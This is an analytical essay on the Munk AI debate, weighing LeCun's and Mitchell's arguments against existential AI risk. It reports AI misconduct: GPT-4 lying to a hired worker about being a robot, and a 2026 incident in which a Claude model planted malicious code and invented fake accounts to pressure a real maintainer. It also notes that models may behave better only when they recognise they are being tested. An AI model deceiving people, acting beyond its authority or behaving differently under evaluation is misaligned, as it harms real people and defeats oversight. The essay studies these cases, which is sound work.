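Byrnes's *Munk AI debate*, a post about the event, compares the two sides to an outside observer and a fire chief talking about fires. Fires rarely spread through modern cities, so the observer may say they aren't much of a threat. The fire chief thinks about them constantly, which is partly why they don't spread. In this comparison, LeCun was predicting that engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise it so that engineers would solve it.

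Unlike the fire chief, who has hoses that work, LeCun hadn't yet built the safety method on which his estimate of "negligible" risk depends.

### The bet on language models

LeCun was much less reassuring about the AI systems already in use. He told The Hub that language models such as ChatGPT "are intrinsically unsafe". He didn't believe that making them larger would produce human-level AI, and he bet that they would disappear within five years, replaced by more controllable systems that could reason and plan.

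His slides for a talk at MIT a month after the debate, LeCun (2023), give a reason for this. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has about a 1 in 23,000 chance. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. The second assumption is false for a model that checks and corrects its work.

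The same slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models were not good for. By October 2026 LeCun had changed his mind about at least mathematics. He said in Seoul that language models do very well at programming and mathematics because those tasks involve predictable sequences, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report. He still thought they understood the physical world poorly. He said that no company has built a fully self-driving car, even though a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice.

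The bet runs until June 2028, so he hasn't lost it yet. But in late 2026 language models are still the leading AI systems, and they have gained some of the abilities he expected from their successors. He has also given himself more time, saying at Davos in January 2025 that something would probably replace them within three to five years, possibly as late as 2030 (Digital Watch, *Debating Technology*). In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he said he considers them a dead end only as a route to human-level AI, and otherwise "a useful tool".

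LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs. The company has $1.03 billion to develop world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He hasn't become more worried. His position in October 2026 is in the headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. When asked about recent incidents in which AI agents had gone rogue, he blamed leaky sandboxes, according to Constantin (2026), *'I think he's completely deluded'*.

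That may explain how the agents got out, but not why they acted as they did. The sandbox was also one of the protections LeCun had described to Griffiths. He had argued that nobody had an incentive to build dangerous machines because people wouldn't want them. Yet companies kept building systems he had called intrinsically unsafe, and people kept using them. LeCun can answer that language models are too limited to threaten humanity, so nobody has yet faced the choice he described. Even so, the models' success makes it harder to assume that people will give up a useful technology because its design is unsafe.

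Unlike LeCun, who wants to give machines goals and limit how they pursue them, Bengio proposed in 2025 a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and answer questions but would not pursue goals in the world. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* describes him as working on it and as the founder of Law Zero, an AI safety nonprofit. People could still give such a system goals by asking it which actions would bring about some result and connecting it to software that carries them out. Bengio also suggests using it to judge whether another AI's plans are dangerous, which is similar to LeCun's 2019 idea that one machine could police another.

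## Mitchell's answer: current systems have no goals, and a truly intelligent one would understand ours

LeCun expects machines to have goals and argues about who will set them. Mitchell rejects an earlier step in Tegmark's argument. She says that current AI systems have no goals of their own, that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also understand what people want, and that superhuman AI is too remote and speculative to count as a threat. Each claim could be true without the others, and they have not held up equally well since the debate.

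### Do current systems form goals?

In her interview with The Hub, Mitchell said that AI systems "have no agency of their own". She thought that stories about scheming machines tended to leave out the people involved. Her example was a New York Times report that OpenAI's GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to block bots) and had lied to the worker. Mitchell looked into it and found that GPT-4 couldn't browse the web or hire anyone. A person typed everything in and suggested using TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs.

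This correction is useful because a person supplied much of the plan, but it doesn't explain the lie, which the model produced. According to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the worker asked the model whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment.

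The same argument came up on stage. According to Video Highlight, one speaker, probably Bengio, accepted that ChatGPT has no goals of its own and has only learned to please people. But people can put a wrapper around such a system that gives it a goal, and deceiving someone may then become a subgoal.

By 2025 Mitchell was putting her point more cautiously. In a public discussion at Princeton with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, published as Narayanan and Mitchell, *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, she said that words like "goals", "beliefs" and "thinking" are what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called pre-scientific concepts. She said people can use the word "reasoning" however they like, because nobody can point to the part of the brain where it happens. She wasn't sure it was meaningful to ask whether AI systems really think.

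That is an equally good reason to distrust the claim that a chatbot wants something and the flat claim that it doesn't. The behavioural definition of a goal avoids this difficulty because it uses no mental terms.

### How an agent gets its goal

By late 2026 the wrapper is an ordinary way of using a language model, and people call the combination an agent. It works roughly like this:

1. A user writes a task, such as "find out why this program crashes and fix it". The wrapper, which is a conventional piece of software, passes the task to the model with a list of tools, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web.
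2. The model writes some reasoning and then a request to use one of the tools.
3. The wrapper carries out the request and adds the result to the text.
4. The model continues from the longer text and requests another action.
5. The loop repeats until the model writes that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or computing.

The feedback matters most. If the program still crashes after the first repair, the new error message goes into the text and the model tries something else. Developers also train models on long tasks by rewarding successful attempts, so some of the persistence comes from the model itself rather than the wrapper. Such an agent is much closer to the chess program than to the thermostat.

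Most of Tegmark's argument still works if a user supplies the goal, since the heat-seeking missile didn't choose its purpose either. The user usually leaves the agent to work out the steps, so a harmless request can still lead to a harmful action. Mitchell told Griffiths that the discussion should be about people using technology in harmful ways, but in this case nobody would have intended harm.

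However, a goal borrowed from a person normally ends with the task. Mitchell pointed out at Princeton that AI systems lack episodic memory, the memory of one's own experiences, so each conversation starts from nothing unless the system can consult a persistent record. An agent can keep notes in a file and read them the next day, but those notes still concern a task someone gave it. To take permanent control of anything, it would probably need an endless task or a goal that it carried from one task to the next.

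### The dumb superintelligence

In her opening speech, Mitchell attacked a familiar scenario in which people ask a superhuman machine to fix climate change and it does so by wiping them out. She called this the fallacy of dumb superintelligence. In her view, a machine can't be smarter than people in every respect and still lack the common sense to see that they want to survive. She argued that intelligence includes insight into one's own goals and the likely effects of one's actions, and that giving a machine without that insight unchecked autonomy and resources would make no sense.

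Mitchell had made this argument before, in a 2021 Munk Debates podcast with Stuart Russell, *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*. She said that if a general-purpose AI burned up all the energy in the universe to do a simple task people had given it, it would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to call it superhuman. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue either beneficial or harmful goals, and that nobody knows how to write down everything people mean by "good" in an objective fixed in advance.

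*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, an essay about the episode, suggests that Russell and Mitchell meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant the ability to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many kinds of goal, while Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful or benevolent. Her usage isn't unusual, since people may hesitate to call a corporation intelligent if it pursues a short-sighted goal very efficiently, however powerful it is.

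But if benevolence is part of what "intelligent" means, then by definition an intelligent machine won't destroy us, and we learn nothing about which machines people will build. The essay proposes dropping the word "intelligent" and asking whether a system could have Russell's kind of ability without Mitchell's kind of helpfulness, and whether such a system would be dangerous.

Mitchell's 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* has a better version of the argument, because it makes a claim about minds rather than about a word. The paper describes four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. One is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain, with little role for the body. Mitchell argues that psychology and neuroscience don't support the idea of a "pure rationality" separable from emotions and culture. Human intelligence comes with desires, a sense of self and common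 sense about the world, and she doubts that anyone could separate them.

Mitchell could be right, but the evidence comes from humans and other animals, which acquired all these things together. Her view also conflicts with that of her debating partner, LeCun. He promises a brilliant machine with no wish to dominate, which depends on intelligence being separable from motives, and on this point he is closer to Russell than to Mitchell.

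### Understanding and caring

In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes replies that "common sense" covers two things. One is knowing facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants. The other is knowing that it's bad to murder your friend and take his stuff, and being moved by that. Some sociopaths have plenty of the factual kind, including knowledge of what other people consider wrong, but that knowledge doesn't motivate them. Byrnes expects AI to turn out the same way unless researchers make a specific effort to prevent it and find new technical ideas.

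The distinction is easier to see in a formula. Suppose a machine scores each plan *a* like this:

*S*(*a*) = *B*(*a*) − *w* × *H*(*a*)

where *B* is how well the plan does the task, *H* is the harm to people that the machine predicts, and *w* is how much that harm counts. Understanding people means predicting *H* accurately, while caring about them means having a large enough *w*. Say one plan scores 10 on the task and does 8 units of harm, and a gentler plan scores 7 and does none. The machine picks the gentler plan only if *w* is above 0.375. If *w* is zero, it picks the harmful plan however well it understands the harm.

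Mitchell can fairly reply that understanding doesn't guarantee indifference either. In the formula, *w* need not be zero, and developers work hard to make it large. Understanding also makes their job easier. "Do what we would approve of" is quite a good instruction to give a machine, but only if the machine can work out what people approve of. So she has a strong answer to the story in which a machine ruins the world by taking a request too literally, but less to say about a machine that knows what people meant and does something else.

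A comment on the essay about the podcast explains how that could happen. A capable AI might easily understand what people mean by their instructions, but it wouldn't necessarily correct the aims its training gave it. Similarly, a person may learn that their parents hoped they would want something different and still keep their own desire.

### The July 2026 incident

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests AI models, bears on both arguments. AISI was measuring the hacking ability of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models, with a capture-the-flag challenge in which the model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, as it usually did at the time, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's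 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

In the worst of them, it attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The *Incident Report* dates the discovery to 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The attack caused no real-world harm, but AISI (2026) described it as a serious incident.

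Mitchell's explanation of the CAPTCHA story doesn't apply here. People asked for the flag, but nobody suggested the fake accounts or typed in the steps. Her more basic claim still holds, because the goal came from people. The testers also made bad behaviour more likely. Cyber Daily reports that they had misconfigured the tasks, leaving no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. They hadn't told the models to avoid social engineering (tricking people into giving access), because it wasn't clear to them that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

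*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why the model acted as it did. The researchers replayed the original test in simulation, studied the model's reasoning, and separately asked it questions about what the test covered. As in July, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The researchers also gave models cybersecurity challenges in 100 varied scenarios and measured whether they would attack someone unconnected to the challenge. The problems were worst in Mythos 5, but models from other companies had similar ones.

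The most important result for Mitchell's argument is that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it told Järviniemi and colleagues, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

This looks like an example of Byrnes's distinction, since the model can recognise the harm and attacks anyway. But it may have believed during the attack that its targets were simulated. In the replays, that belief would have been right, because the whole scene was a simulation. It doesn't excuse the original attack, where the maintainer was real and the model had bad reasons for thinking otherwise, but it leaves some doubt about what the model thought it was doing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted AISI as unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

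Or the model may have had the knowledge but failed to apply it while busy with the task, as a late driver may know the speed limit but not think of it. This would fit Mitchell's complaint at Princeton that AI systems lack metacognition, or awareness of their own thinking. On this reading, Mythos 5 was dumb, in her sense of the word, more than callous. But it was also able to write malicious code and invent people to lobby for it. Mythos 5 does show that considerable ability and poor judgement can go together, and that people will give such a system internet access, at least in a test. It can't refute a claim about superintelligence, because it is not smarter than people in every respect.

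Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the models may behave no better in ordinary use. In September 2026, however, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than the company's previous models.

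We can learn very little about lasting goals from this incident. Mythos 5 was looking for the flag because its testers had asked for it, and there is no sign that it had any goal once a run was over. To find a lasting goal, researchers would need to see a model steer towards the same unrequested outcome in unrelated tasks, or continue a task after someone had cancelled it. The nine runs in 43 also came from a faulty test with the safeguards off, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

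### How remote is superhuman AI?

Mitchell told The Hub that she couldn't possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years, but she was much more confident about the foreseeable future. In the debate, the opponents of the motion pointed out that people in the 1950s and 60s had wrongly predicted dangerous superintelligent machines. Mitchell wanted scientific evidence, and compared restricting AI because of unfounded speculation to halting vaccines for the same reason. Bengio answered that there is no evidence for a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn, but there is clear evidence that AI systems keep improving.

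LeCun didn't share her timescale. As Byrnes understood the four positions, Tegmark and Bengio thought superhuman AI might arrive in five to 20 years. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in the same period, though not through language models. Mitchell thought neither language models nor LeCun's research would produce dangerous AI in the foreseeable future. The two opponents of the motion therefore had incompatible reasons for dismissing the risk. LeCun has designed safety measures for a machine that he won't be able to build if Mitchell is right about his research, and her reassurance about timing fails if that research succeeds on schedule.

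Part of her 2023 view now looks too confident. As she expected, AI hasn't replaced everything people do, but its autonomy has grown quickly. AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks leading models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. That spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. AISI describes its set of tasks as narrow, and a computer can often check at once whether a hack has worked, so AI may be improving more slowly at other kinds of work.

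Mitchell raised this kind of doubt at Princeton in 2025 about Bill Gates's prediction that AI would replace doctors and teachers within a decade. In the 1980s, she said, people had expected the same from expert systems, programs built from rules that engineers collected by interviewing professionals. Those systems failed because much of what a doctor knows is hard to put into words. She also argued that a model that passes the bar exam may be unable to do other things we would expect of a person who passed it.

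One of Mitchell's examples, that ChatGPT couldn't draw a room without an elephant in it, had just gone out of date. Narayanan told the audience that new image generators from Google and OpenAI didn't seem to have the problem, and Mitchell replied, "I have to update my talk every three days now." Her general point about tests still holds without that example, but it is a poor basis for confidence about what AI will be unable to do in 30 years. Byrnes objects to anyone being 99% sure of that, in either direction. Thirty years before the debate, deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was an obscure part of the field.

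Mitchell also argued that society is resilient. She told Griffiths that AI could magnify disinformation and bias and perhaps disrupt economies, but that institutions and technologies protect us in layers from sudden shocks. The July incident gives her argument some support, since AISI's security team caught the attack, which did no damage. It is less clear that the same layers would protect us from a system that could study them and plan around them.

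The motion didn't set a date, so it could still be true even if Mitchell is right about the timescale. Byrnes points out that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat. Mitchell could reply that nobody can predict the path of AI the way astronomers can calculate a meteor's. Byrnes answers with a second example, a fleet of alien spaceships that comes closer to Earth every year. Nobody would have a tested model of what the aliens might do, but it would be absurd to call the danger negligible. However, people in that example can already see the ships, and superhuman AI doesn't exist yet, so the comparison depends on how strong the evidence is that today's agents are early versions of it.
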